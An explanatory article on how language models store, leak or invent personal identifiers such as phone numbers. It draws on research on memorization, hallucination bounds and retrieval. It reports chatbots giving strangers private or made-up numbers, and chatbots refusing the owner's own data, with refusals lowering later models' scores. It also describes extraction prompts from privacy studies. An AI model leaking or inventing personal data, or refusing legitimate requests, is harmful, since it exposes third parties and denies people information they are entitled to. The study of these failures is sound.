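# Personal data in language models: why phone numbers and addresses are rarely recalled, and how an external datastore can supply them

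## Personal identifiers and the three places to keep them

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on language models, and people now ask them for details they once got from a directory or a receptionist, such as a pharmacy's WhatsApp number, a colleague's email address or a supplier's office address. A developer can train such a detail into the model, someone can include it in the text that accompanies the question, or a program can fetch it from a separate collection of records when the question arrives. The choice affects how often the answer is right, what it costs, whether anyone can correct or delete the detail later, and who else can get it.

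### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a single character, a word or part of a word (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*). Common words usually get their own token, but a ten-digit phone number is split into single digits or groups of two or three, depending on the model.

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token. Many chatbots instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is one reason the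 same question can get different answers.

If a model generating a phone number gives the digit 7 a probability of 12 percent and every other digit a little less, greedy decoding outputs the 7, just as it would at 99 percent. Either way, the reader sees a complete ten-digit number and can't tell from it how probable each digit was.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training. A model often has many billions of them. During training, a program runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, even during ordinary conversation. The prompt changes with every use. It is all the text the model reads before it answers, including the developer's instructions, the conversation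 so far and any records that a program has inserted.

Searching a collection of records also often relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly hundreds or thousands of them, that represents a piece of text. Brown and colleagues describe how models learn to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so the embedding of "When does the clinic open?" is close to that of "Surgery hours". A search program can therefore find a relevant record that shares no words with the question. Embeddings work badly for phone numbers, because two numbers that differ in one digit look much alike but reach unrelated people. In practice, the search has to rely on the name or the description.

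### What sets an identifier apart

A personal identifier is a string that identifies one person or can be used to contact them, such as a phone number, an email address or a home address. Most identifiers have a recognisable format. In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used simple pattern-matching rules to find the phone numbers and email addresses in around 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. But Brown and colleagues point out that people don't always use the usual format, and sometimes spell numbers out in words or write an email address as "first initial last name at gmail dot com".

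Identifiers are hard for a model to recall because they are arbitrary. A model that had never seen the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" could still work it out from thousands of mentions of ministries, embassies and presidents, but nothing about a person implies her phone number. There are ten billion ten-digit strings, and if they are assigned at random, knowing nine digits of a number doesn't help a model predict the tenth. Email addresses are easier because many employers build them from first name and surname, so a model can guess one correctly without having seen it. Home addresses fall between the two. Towns and postcodes go together and street names recur across a country, but a model can't infer the house number from these patterns.

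Identifiers are also rare. Many pages state the capital of France in many wordings, but a private phone number may appear on only one page that few people have opened. Even an identifier that is repeated often can be private. Brown and colleagues give the example of a company credit card number that employees constantly share with each other but keep secret from everyone else.

An identifier also has to be exact. A summary of a novel is still mostly good if one detail is wrong, but a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person or no one. If a model got each digit right 90 percent of the time, independently, it would get a whole ten-digit number right only about 35 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent per digit, roughly one number in ten would be wrong.

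### Leakage and supply

Brown and colleagues say language models should reveal private information only "in the right contexts and to the right people". A model can fail by leaking personal data to someone who should not receive it, or by not supplying the correct data to someone entitled to it. A chatbot that refuses every request for a phone number never leaks one, but it is no use to a person who needs to ring a colleague. By contrast, Novak (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that American cities once delivered a printed phone book with a near-complete list of residents' numbers and addresses to every home, and people thought it perfectly normal.

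Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on its context as well as on the string disclosed. Brown and colleagues note that a phone number is sensitive if it belongs to a private person but not if it belongs to a company, and that a software developer may post a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact details without meaning them for every other use. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which describes any flow of information by five features: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is passed on. Changing any one of them can make an acceptable disclosure a violation. In one of the Enron emails, an employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number so that the company could set up insurance. It was sensible to send the number to that colleague,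 but the wife did not work at Enron, and her number is now in a collection of emails that researchers use to train and test language models.

The same model can leak personal data and also fail to provide it when asked. Suppose a model was trained on web pages that contain a woman's phone number. A stranger who types the words that preceded the number on one of those pages may get the real digits, because the model is continuing a familiar text. A colleague who asks for the number by her name gets ten invented digits. Reproducing a passage depends on memorization, while answering a question about a person depends on association, which is a separate ability. Fixing one failure would therefore not fix the other. A filter that keeps the number from the stranger would not help the model recall it for the colleague.

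Something close to this has happened outside the laboratory. The journalist Pérez Colomé reports in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono* (2026) that Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from people trying to reach businesses. They contacted him about a refund from an online pharmacy, a used mountain bike and an order of mangoes in Toledo, among other things. Most of the mistakes Fernando could trace came from Google's Gemini Flash, and one came from ChatGPT, which had given his number to a Russian cook looking for restaurant work. The mistakes also exposed other people's data to Fernando, as when one woman sent him an enquiry about an intimate medical treatment with her name and photograph attached. *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an OECD incident record, describes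 an earlier case in which a man asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number.

Nobody has established where Fernando's number came from. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) gives several possible explanations. Fernando, who has had the number since 2021, suspects that it once belonged to a business. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have appeared on commercial pages that were included in the systems' data. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge, suggests instead that the models may have made it up. The digits they invent are not evenly random, so some combinations recur, and one of these may happen to be a working phone number. Google also mentioned a possible hallucination, the usual term for invented output. An ordinary web search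 for the number found nothing, which is consistent with either an invented number or an old page that has since disappeared.

Two companies' products gave the same number, which is weak evidence of a shared source. There is only one ChatGPT case, though, and models trained on similar text might also tend to produce the same digits. Fernando gets the calls either way, but the remedy depends on the explanation. A company can find and remove a number that came from an old web page, but there is no record to delete if the models generated the number without a source.

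Novak's test on himself shows how both failures can arise in a few minutes of conversation. ChatGPT gave him a real phone number and home address, both several years out of date, which it had apparently found in a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he made to a US agency in 2016. When he asked for another number for Matt Novak in California, it gave him one that belonged to a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles. It had therefore failed to give Novak usable details of his own and had disclosed a namesake's number to a stranger. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give his phone number, which was also a failure of supply because he was its owner. But a chatbot usually cannot check who is typing, so refusing everyone who claims to be Novak means refusing the real one too. One journalist's trial is little evidence of how often any of these products leak, and their behaviour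 changes with each new version.

### A directory of 10,000 people

A fictional directory makes the three places easier to compare. It lists 10,000 people, each with a name, a random ten-digit phone number and an address. One entry is "Doris Pettifer, 5550147392, 14 Fennel Street". The aim is an assistant that gives Doris's number only to people who should have it.

To put the directory into the weights, a developer would turn each line into sentences, such as "Doris Pettifer's phone number is 5550147392", and train an existing model on them. Each occurrence of a fact during training, in any wording, is an exposure, and the developer would arrange many exposures for each person. If the training works, the developer no longer needs the directory, because the model gives the right digits a high probability whenever someone asks for Doris's number. No line in the weights holds her entry. The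 model produces the digits from the same billions of numbers it uses to produce French grammar and recipes. If Doris changes her number, the developer has to alter the model, and everyone who uses that model shares the same weights.

Putting the records in the prompt requires no training. A program can paste all 10,000 lines above the user's question and let the model find the right one. At around 20 tokens a line, the model has to process about 200,000 tokens to answer a question about one person. If the program already knows that the question concerns Doris, it can insert only her line, and the model only has to copy her ten-digit number. Once someone corrects a line, the next prompt will contain the new number. However, the model can use anything in the prompt when it answers, including lines about people the user should not be asking about.

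A datastore keeps the directory outside the weights, in a collection of records that a program searches when a question comes in. An ordinary database lookup is enough for an exact name, and embeddings help with vaguer requests, such as "the Pettifer woman on Fennel Street". In the most common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the program puts the records it finds in the prompt and the model answers from them, so a datastore is often a way to choose which few records go in the prompt.

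Huang and colleagues study a different arrangement, the kNN-LM, which stores much smaller items. An encoder, itself a language model, turns each stretch of stored text into an embedding. The datastore uses this embedding as a key and stores the word that came next as its value. For Doris, the key would represent "Doris Pettifer's phone number is" and the value would be the beginning of her number. When the model processes similar text, the system looks up the nearest keys and mixes their values into the model's next-token probabilities. In both arrangements, an administrator can change Doris's entry without changing the weights, and the search program can check who is asking before it fetches anything, if somebody has built in that check.

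### Who may ask

The safety of each design depends largely on who can query the system. With an index of the public web, anyone may ask about anyone. Most people in the records don't know they are there, and a forgotten PDF becomes as easy to reach as a home page. Fewer people can query a company's records, and they need different levels of access. Staff may need one another's numbers, and a customer may need his own details but not his neighbour's. A person's own contacts are, in the simplest case, available only to that person.

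Huang and colleagues make the same distinction. They worry about a service provider, such as a financial institution, that connects a model to its private records and lets outsiders query it. A hostile user can then try to extract the records, and their experiments show that this can work. They leave aside a tool that completes one user's emails from that user's own mailbox because, they argue, an attacker would have no way to access it. This is reasonable as long as only the owner can send text to the tool or see its output, but not if the tool starts answering incoming mail by itself.

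Suppose the 10,000 people in the directory work for one firm, and the firm connects the directory to an assistant that only employees can open. A colleague who asks for Doris Pettifer's number gets it, and in most workplaces nobody would object. If the firm then uses the same assistant and datastore to answer customers' questions on its public website, the correct answer to the same question becomes a leak, although in Nissenbaum's terms only the recipient has changed.

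## Why weights store phone numbers and addresses poorly

A model's weights usually fail to retain a private phone number because it appears too rarely in the training text. Space is rarely the problem, since large models have billions of parameters and about 17 can hold a phone number under good conditions. When asked for a number it hasn't retained, a model often makes one up.

### The information in ten digits

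A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and each additional bit doubles the number of options. A random ten-digit number is one of 10^10 possibilities, so storing it takes log₂(10^10) ≈ 33.2 bits, or about 3.3 bits per digit.

Storing other people's phone numbers doesn't make the next one easier to store. If the phone company assigns numbers at random, a model that has memorized 9,999 lines of a 10,000-line directory still has about ten billion equally likely candidates for the last number, Doris Pettifer's. Each number therefore takes about 33.2 bits, and all 10,000 take about 332,000. That is only 42 kilobytes, less than most photographs, but no encoding can make random numbers smaller on average.

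Many other personal details carry less information. A birthday without the year carries about 8.5 bits. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that the founding year of an institution carries about 9 bits once the plausible era is known. A detail also carries less information if it follows a pattern. If Doris's employer gave every employee a phone number with the same first six digits, the last four would carry only 13.3 bits. Her address carries about 15.6 bits if she could live in any of a town's 50,000 homes, and almost none if the model already holds the address of the brother she lives with.

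### A minimum number of parameters

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, turn this kind of count into a lower bound on the size of a model. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Doris Pettifer", "phone number" and "5550147392". A model that can learn any such collection of facts in its weights must satisfy

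P ≥ (|N| / b) × Σ log₂|Vₐ|

Here P is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits per parameter. N is the set of names, so |N| is the number of people. Vₐ is the set of values that attribute a can take, and |Vₐ| is its size. The sum runs over all attributes, which in the directory are phone number and address.

The proof compares the number of possible directories with the number of possible models:

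1. One person can have any of |Vₐ| values for each attribute, so the number of possible entries for that person is the product of all the |Vₐ|. For |N| people, the number of possible directories is that product raised to the power |N|. With phone numbers alone, the 10,000-person directory has (10^10)^10,000 possible versions, which is a 1 followed by 100,000 zeros.
2. P parameters of b bits each contain bP bits in total, so they have at most 2^(bP) different settings.
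3. Under greedy decoding, a model with one particular setting always gives the same answer to the same question. It can therefore match at most one directory perfectly. If the model is to be able to learn every possible directory, there must be at least as many settings as directories.
4. Taking log₂ of both counts gives bP ≥ |N| × Σ log₂|Vₐ|, and dividing by b gives the bound.

At 16 bits per parameter, a common choice, storing the directory's 332,000 bits of phone numbers takes at least about 20,800 parameters. Adding addresses from a town of 50,000 homes raises the minimum to about 30,500.

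The bound applies to a model whose design is fixed before anyone sees the directory. Otherwise, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*, a designer could write a known set of facts into the architecture and need no trainable parameters. The bound also leaves out the difficulty of training, which may never find a suitable setting of the weights even if one exists. Most importantly, the requirement grows in proportion to the number of facts. Houliston and colleagues prove that a model that looks facts up in a database avoids this growth.

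They also measured how many parameters small models need in practice. They invented people and gave each one a birthplace, a birth date, a current address and an occupation, chosen from 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values. They then trained models of about 2,000 to 600,000 parameters from scratch and, for each number of facts, recorded the smallest model that recalled at least 95 percent of them. The averages over ten runs lay close to the line

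parameters = 8.14 × facts + 5,171

although the smallest data sets followed a somewhat flatter curve. By this line, 10,000 facts need about 86,600 parameters. The facts carry 7.8 bits each on average, so 8.14 parameters per fact means slightly less than one bit per parameter. At that rate a phone number would need about 35 parameters. The invented addresses were also much easier than real ones, because 213 possible values amount to only 7.7 bits.

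In another version of the experiment, the family name determined some of the values. In the extreme case, all members of a family shared a birthplace, an address and an occupation. The more the values depended on the family name, the fewer parameters the models needed. Real addresses have some of this regularity because people in the same household share one, but relatives' mobile numbers usually have nothing in common.

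### Capacity depends on exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity on a larger scale. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with about 47.6 bits of random detail such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on the biographies and used the models' errors to calculate how many bits each had stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models held about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best held about 1 bit per parameter.

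The result after 1,000 exposures also held for data that looks more like phone numbers. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the biographies with random ID strings and varied their length and the number of possible characters, the best models again stored about 2 bits per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each hardly changed capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

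*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter. This estimate includes all the information a model holds about its particular training text, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) treats the two measurements as complementary. The choice matters little here, because a phone number needs about 17 parameters at 2 bits per parameter and about 9 at 3.6.

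At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for about 420 million phone numbers if it stored nothing else. Even at 1 bit per parameter, it could hold about 210 million. The 10,000-person directory would take up a tiny fraction of that capacity.

A developer who wants a model to store a directory in its weights can train it on many sentences containing each entry. At about 20 tokens a sentence, 1,000 sentences for each of 10,000 people come to 200 million tokens, which is a manageable amount of training. Nobody does this for a private number that appears on one old web page. Each time the model trains on the number, its weights change only slightly, and the same weights are also used to predict all the other text. After a few exposures, the correct digits may be only a little more likely than the wrong ones.

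A model's capacity for useful facts also depends on the rest of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with "junk" biographies, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. The junk was drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training, while the rest usually appeared only once or twice. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, adding the junk cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of about 20. More exposures recovered most of the loss. At 1,000 exposures, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without junk. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, there was no loss.

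| Training conditions in Allen-Zhu and Li | Bits per parameter | Parameters for one phone number | Parameters for 10,000 phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | about 2 | 17 | 166,000 |
| 100 exposures | about 1 | 33 | 332,000 |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths junk | about 0.05 | 660 | 6.6 million |

The last two columns apply the measured rates to random ten-digit numbers. Even in the worst row, the directory needs less than a thousandth of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. But each useful fact in that row appeared 100 times in training. A private number on the web is more like the details of the junk people, of which the models learned almost nothing.

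Allen-Zhu and Li lessened the damage without extra exposures by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography. At 100 exposures, the loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page. Marking sources this way would help a model retain what a reliable site publishes, but it would do little for a number that appears once on an obscure page.

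How a tokenizer splits digits seems to matter much less. In the same experiments, very small LLaMA-style models stored facts better with a tokenizer that could treat a year such as 1991 as one token than with one that split it into four digits. Larger models showed no such benefit. This was a side result about years and may not carry over to phone numbers.

A phone number has to be exact, so partial learning is of little use. Suppose training has stored 23 of the 33 bits in Doris's number. The model has then narrowed ten billion candidates to about 1,000. If those candidates are equally likely, it will still give the wrong number about 999 times out of 1,000.

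### Rare facts in recent models

Li tested how well 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, recall real-world facts, using about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. For about half the questions in the most obscure tier, the model has to name a little-known computer scientist's research field and one real item connected with their work, such as a paper or a co-author. The best models got about 22 to 28 percent of this tier right, and the median model about 8 percent. Li notes that some of these correct answers were lucky or partly informed guesses. A model can guess a research field or a founding year this way, but it has practically no chance of guessing a ten-digit phone number.

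Among models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. Once Li had allowed for size, release date made no detectable difference, even though newer models reason much better than older ones of the same size. Better training methods can make a small model reason well, but they can't help it work out a fact that doesn't follow from other facts.

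Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern in scholarly references, which, like personal identifiers, must be right in every detail. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of the results with an automated service. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic.

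Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and noise. A network stores more facts than its internal representations have separate directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Frequent mention strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. The model recalls a fact when its signal rises above the interference. The researchers say this account fits their data, but acknowledge that others could too.

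Their results also qualify the claim that rarity matters more than size. Across 16 models of known size, model size explained 42 percent of the variation in scores, and the number of works on the topic explained a further 18 percent. A large model can therefore retain facts that a small one loses, even when those facts appear equally often in their training data. However, the number of works on a topic is only a rough guide to how often any one reference appeared in that data. Unlike an experiment with controlled exposures, the study also can't separate the effect of frequency from other differences between topics.

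A model can also store a fact in its weights but fail to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5 percent of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages when it saw the preceding text, but could answer direct questions about only 63.3 percent of those. This weakens any explanation of errors that relies on storage alone. But developers probably prioritize Wikipedia in training, so a model may still see its obscure facts far more often than a private phone number.

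### Why the model invents a number

Suppose Doris's number never appeared in training. The model has still learned from thousands of other phone numbers that digits follow "phone number is", and how many to expect. Its best prediction is to spread probability across all the plausible numbers, but the software that generates text still outputs one complete number.

Small models in the study by Smith and colleagues filled in references in much the same way. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Invented phone numbers may be similarly uneven, as Hernández-Orallo suggested in Fernando's case.

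*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) shows that good prediction leads to such inventions even when the training text contains no errors. The argument starts with a method from the 1950s for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. For example, a reader might go through a long series of documents, each of which gives one person's phone number. If 20 percent of the documents so far give a number that has appeared only once, new people are still turning up often, and about 20 percent of the next documents will give a number that has not appeared before.

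A model that predicts the documents well should therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to numbers that are absent from its training text. But nothing in that text shows which of these numbers are correct. Each person has one correct number and 9,999,999,999 incorrect ones, so almost all of that 20 percent falls on incorrect numbers. If the model samples from these probabilities, about 20 percent of its statements about phone numbers will be false.

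The argument depends on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. Kalai and Vempala also assume that the documents are independent samples and contain no false facts, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that the unseen possibilities are, on average, about equally likely to be true.

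Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that training examples give either this answer or "I don't know". The questions people later ask must also follow the same distribution as those in training. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the error rate then satisfies

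error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in training, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. δ measures how far the model is from calibration by comparing the probability the model gives its more confident answers with how often such answers occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after the initial training, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

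For example, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model, which has had only this initial training, should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This rule of thumb is reliable only when the correction terms are small. With a billion training examples, the term containing N lowers the minimum by only half a percentage point. For phone numbers, the term 2/E is practically zero, so the minimum error rate is about 19.5 percent, less δ. With a million examples the minimum falls to about 8 percent, and for a model trained only on 10,000 lines of a directory, the formula gives no useful minimum. The bound therefore matters for models trained on a large part of the web.

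The bound concerns questions about people whose numbers never appeared in training. The numbers that appeared once indicate how many such people there are, but a model might remember every one of those numbers perfectly. Real models can also misremember numbers they have seen, so their error rates may be higher than the bound. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to invent references that appear many times in training, but they suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The references that Smith and colleagues collected show that such errors happen.

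Random phone numbers fit the assumptions better than birthdays do, because a guess at a random ten-digit number is right once in ten billion times, compared with about once in 365 for a birthday. None of these studies measured what share of phone numbers appear only once in a training set. That share is probably high for private individuals and lower for companies that print their number on every page. Developers also remove duplicate pages from their training text, which can leave only one copy of a number that had several.

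How often an invented phone number reaches a stranger depends on the share of valid numbers in use. If one in five were in use, about one in five randomly invented valid numbers would ring a real phone.

### When the model can say "I don't know"

A finished chatbot can avoid inventing numbers despite the bound. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never give a wrong number. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. Both systems avoid the bound because they are not calibrated to the training text. Web pages that mention Doris's phone number normally go on to give it, so a model that predicts such pages well will rarely continue with "I don't know".

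Developers can change this in post-training, the stage in which they teach a model to behave as an assistant, by rewarding it for answering when it is likely to be right and for expressing uncertainty when it isn't. The probabilities the model assigns to digits can help distinguish these cases. A ten-digit number recalled with 99 percent probability per digit has a probability of about 90 percent as a whole, whereas one picked when all digits are equally likely at every step has a probability of one in ten billion.

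Post-training often fails to make models say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only improve the score.

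The incentive to guess is tiny for phone numbers, because a guess almost never succeeds. But benchmarks contain many multiple-choice questions and questions about dates, where guessing does improve scores, and a model that learns to guess on those may also guess phone numbers. This carryover is a conjecture, but it would explain why a model gives a number it has almost no chance of getting right.

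Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should include a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right would earn p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points. The phone number with 99 percent probability per digit would just exceed this threshold, but one with 98 percent per digit would not, because its overall probability is about 82 percent.

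Answering "I don't know" instead of inventing a number prevents a call to the wrong person, but it doesn't give Doris's colleague her number. It can also make a model withhold facts it could have recalled. In Li's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5 percent of the questions correctly, Opus 4.7 67.6 percent and Opus 4.8 61.9 percent. The later versions refused more often, and Li thinks this explains the decline better than a loss of knowledge.

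## Why a model that has seen a number may not give it when asked by name

A model that has memorized the web page with Doris Pettifer's number may still give the wrong digits when her colleague asks for it, because a model can learn to produce the number after the page's wording without learning to produce it after a question.

### Memorization and association

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022; not the Huang and colleagues who studied the kNN-LM) distinguished memorization from association in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, as far as they knew for the first time. They say a model has memorized a piece of personal information if some sequence in its training data makes it produce that information under greedy decoding. The model can associate the information with its owner if it also produces it from a prompt, usually containing the owner's name, that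 an attacker could write without seeing the training data.

The researchers tested three GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The models' training text included the Enron emails, so the researchers could look up exactly which words came before each email address. They left out addresses at Enron itself, because a model could build most of them from the pattern of first name, full stop, surname. They also left out addresses with rare domains (the part after the @) and people with long names, which left 3,238 name and address pairs. For each pair, the model generated 100 tokens, and the first email address in them counted as its answer.

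| Prompt | Correct addresses out of 3,238 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens that preceded the address in training | 285 | 8.80% |
| An email header containing the name | 40 | 1.24% |
| "the email address of [name] is" | 1 | 0.03% |
| The same wording, with the domain and five examples | 1,200 | 37.06% |
| A simple guessing rule, with the same domain and examples | 1,517 | 46.85% |

The first four rows show the largest model's results. It rarely recovered an address even when given the original context, and those it did recover were mostly ones that appeared often in the emails, with a median of 30 appearances compared with 6 for the whole set. It did far worse when asked the plain question, offering an address for about half of the names and getting only one right.

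The header in the second row imitates the top of a forwarded email, with the line "Original Message" followed by "From:", the name and "[mailto:". When Huang and colleagues removed everything before the name, the number of correct addresses fell from 40 to none. The removed words contain no information about the person, so the researchers concluded that the model was mainly continuing a familiar sequence. With the full header, the model also got 0.19 percent right for an equal number of Enron contacts whose addresses did not appear in the training text. Guessing would therefore explain about six of the 40 correct addresses. The researchers acknowledge that the header doesn't strictly meet the definition of association, because they found it by reading the training data.

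The 37 percent in the fourth row is mostly guesswork rather than leaked addresses. The five examples were other people's addresses at the same domain, and they showed how that organisation builds an address from a name. The guessing rule applied the most common pattern among the examples to the new name, and it beat the model with no memory of any address. All but 17 of the model's 1,200 correct answers followed a standard pattern of this kind. Phone numbers have no such pattern, so five colleagues' numbers would at most reveal the digits that their employer's lines share.

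### One fact and two ways of asking

A model that fails the plain question may have stored the address too weakly, or it may have stored it well but be unable to produce it in response to that wording. The Enron experiment can't distinguish these cases, because nobody controlled how often or in what form the model saw each address. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that can distinguish them.

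They invented 2,000 countries with capitals and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages:

1. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 of the countries only in statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other copy saw the same countries in that form and in four more: a label with a colon, a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction.
2. In the second stage, both copies trained on the other 1,000 countries. They saw identical text, all of it statements, and met each fact about eleven times.

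The researchers then tested both copies on 300 of the countries from the second stage. Each copy gave the right capital more than 99 percent of the time when prompted with "The capital of X is". They also tried "- Capital of X:", a list format that neither copy had seen in either stage. The copy that had seen only statements was right 0.0 percent of the time with this prompt, and the other copy was right 97.7 percent of the time. The statements-only copy still scored 0.0 percent after four times as much training on the new facts.

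The successful copy had learned something in the first stage that did not depend on the facts. When Jang and colleagues gave every country in that stage the wrong capital, later recall through the list form was still 63.9 percent. When the first stage covered currencies instead of capitals, recall was 90.0 percent.

To find the cause, the researchers swapped hidden states between prompts. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that also reflects the text before that token. The hidden state at the last token feeds directly into the prediction of what comes next. The researchers ran the copy that had learned only statements on "The capital of X is" and saved the last token's state from an early layer. They then ran the same copy on the list form, "- Capital of X:", and replaced its state with the saved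 one. Recall rose from 0.0 to 96.3 percent. The opposite swap, which put the list form's state into the statement, cut recall from 99.7 to 2.3 percent.

The saved state seems to determine whether the model uses the fact it has stored. It doesn't need to contain the name of the capital, because a state saved from a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1 percent, and so did one saved from a prompt about a currency, at 94.6 percent. A random state of the same size restored nothing. A state from another country can't identify country X, so that information must reach the answer from elsewhere in the prompt.

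The words just before the answer affected recall most. Ending the list form with "is" instead of a colon raised recall from 0.0 to 94.8 percent, while adding 30 tokens of unrelated text at the start of the prompt made almost no difference. Training on several forms did not make recall reliable for every wording, either. After "X's capital is", even the copy with the varied first stage was right only 16.5 percent of the time.

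A model trained on the directory might therefore complete "Doris Pettifer's phone number is" but fail on "Pettifer, Doris, tel:". The developer would not need to write every entry in every form. In a further test, Jang and colleagues put 5 percent of the new facts into the five forms and left the rest as statements. Recall of those statement-only facts through the list form rose from 0.0 to 38.1 percent. With 20 percent of the facts in the five forms, it reached 74.4 percent.

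The effect is weaker in some other models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is larger and had different initial training, recalled 60.3 percent of the capitals through the list form after seeing only statements. Developers also train chatbots on very many questions and answers, which probably has much of the effect that the varied first stage had on Pythia, so there is little reason to expect a current chatbot to fail because of a colon. Jang and colleagues warn that larger models and further training may change the result, and they tested neither phone numbers nor facts from ordinary web text.

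### Saying the same thing in different words

Pythia's facts came in short sentences that put the country right before its capital. But a phone number on a web page may be several lines away from its owner's name, so the model can associate it with the wrong thing.

Allen-Zhu and Li showed how this happens in an earlier study of 100,000 invented people. Each person had one six-sentence biography, which always gave the birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in that order. They trained models until the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. When asked the same questions about the other half, the models answered 9.7 percent correctly. They did best on birth dates, at 33 percent, because the birth date came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters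 also failed, even though it had been trained on every biography 1,350 times.

Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent when each person had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders. It reached only 41 percent when the wording changed but the order stayed the same, and 70 percent with five shuffled versions of the same six sentences.

To see where the models had stored the facts, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the hidden states at different points in the biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the classifier was correct about 2 percent of the time until the words just before the employer's name. The model had learned, in effect, that someone born on this date in this town who studied this subject at this university works for Meta. It could recite the biography, but it could infer almost nothing about the employer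 from the person's name alone. In the model that had seen five varied biographies per person, the classifier was nearly always correct as soon as the person's name appeared.

A private number that appears on one web page is like the single biography. If a choir's page lists its rehearsal times, its hall, its secretary Doris Pettifer and then a number for enquiries, a model may tie the digits to the rehearsal times as much as to Doris. A hundred exact copies of the page would only repeat the same wording, so they would probably help the model recite the page without making it much more likely to give the number when asked for Doris's.

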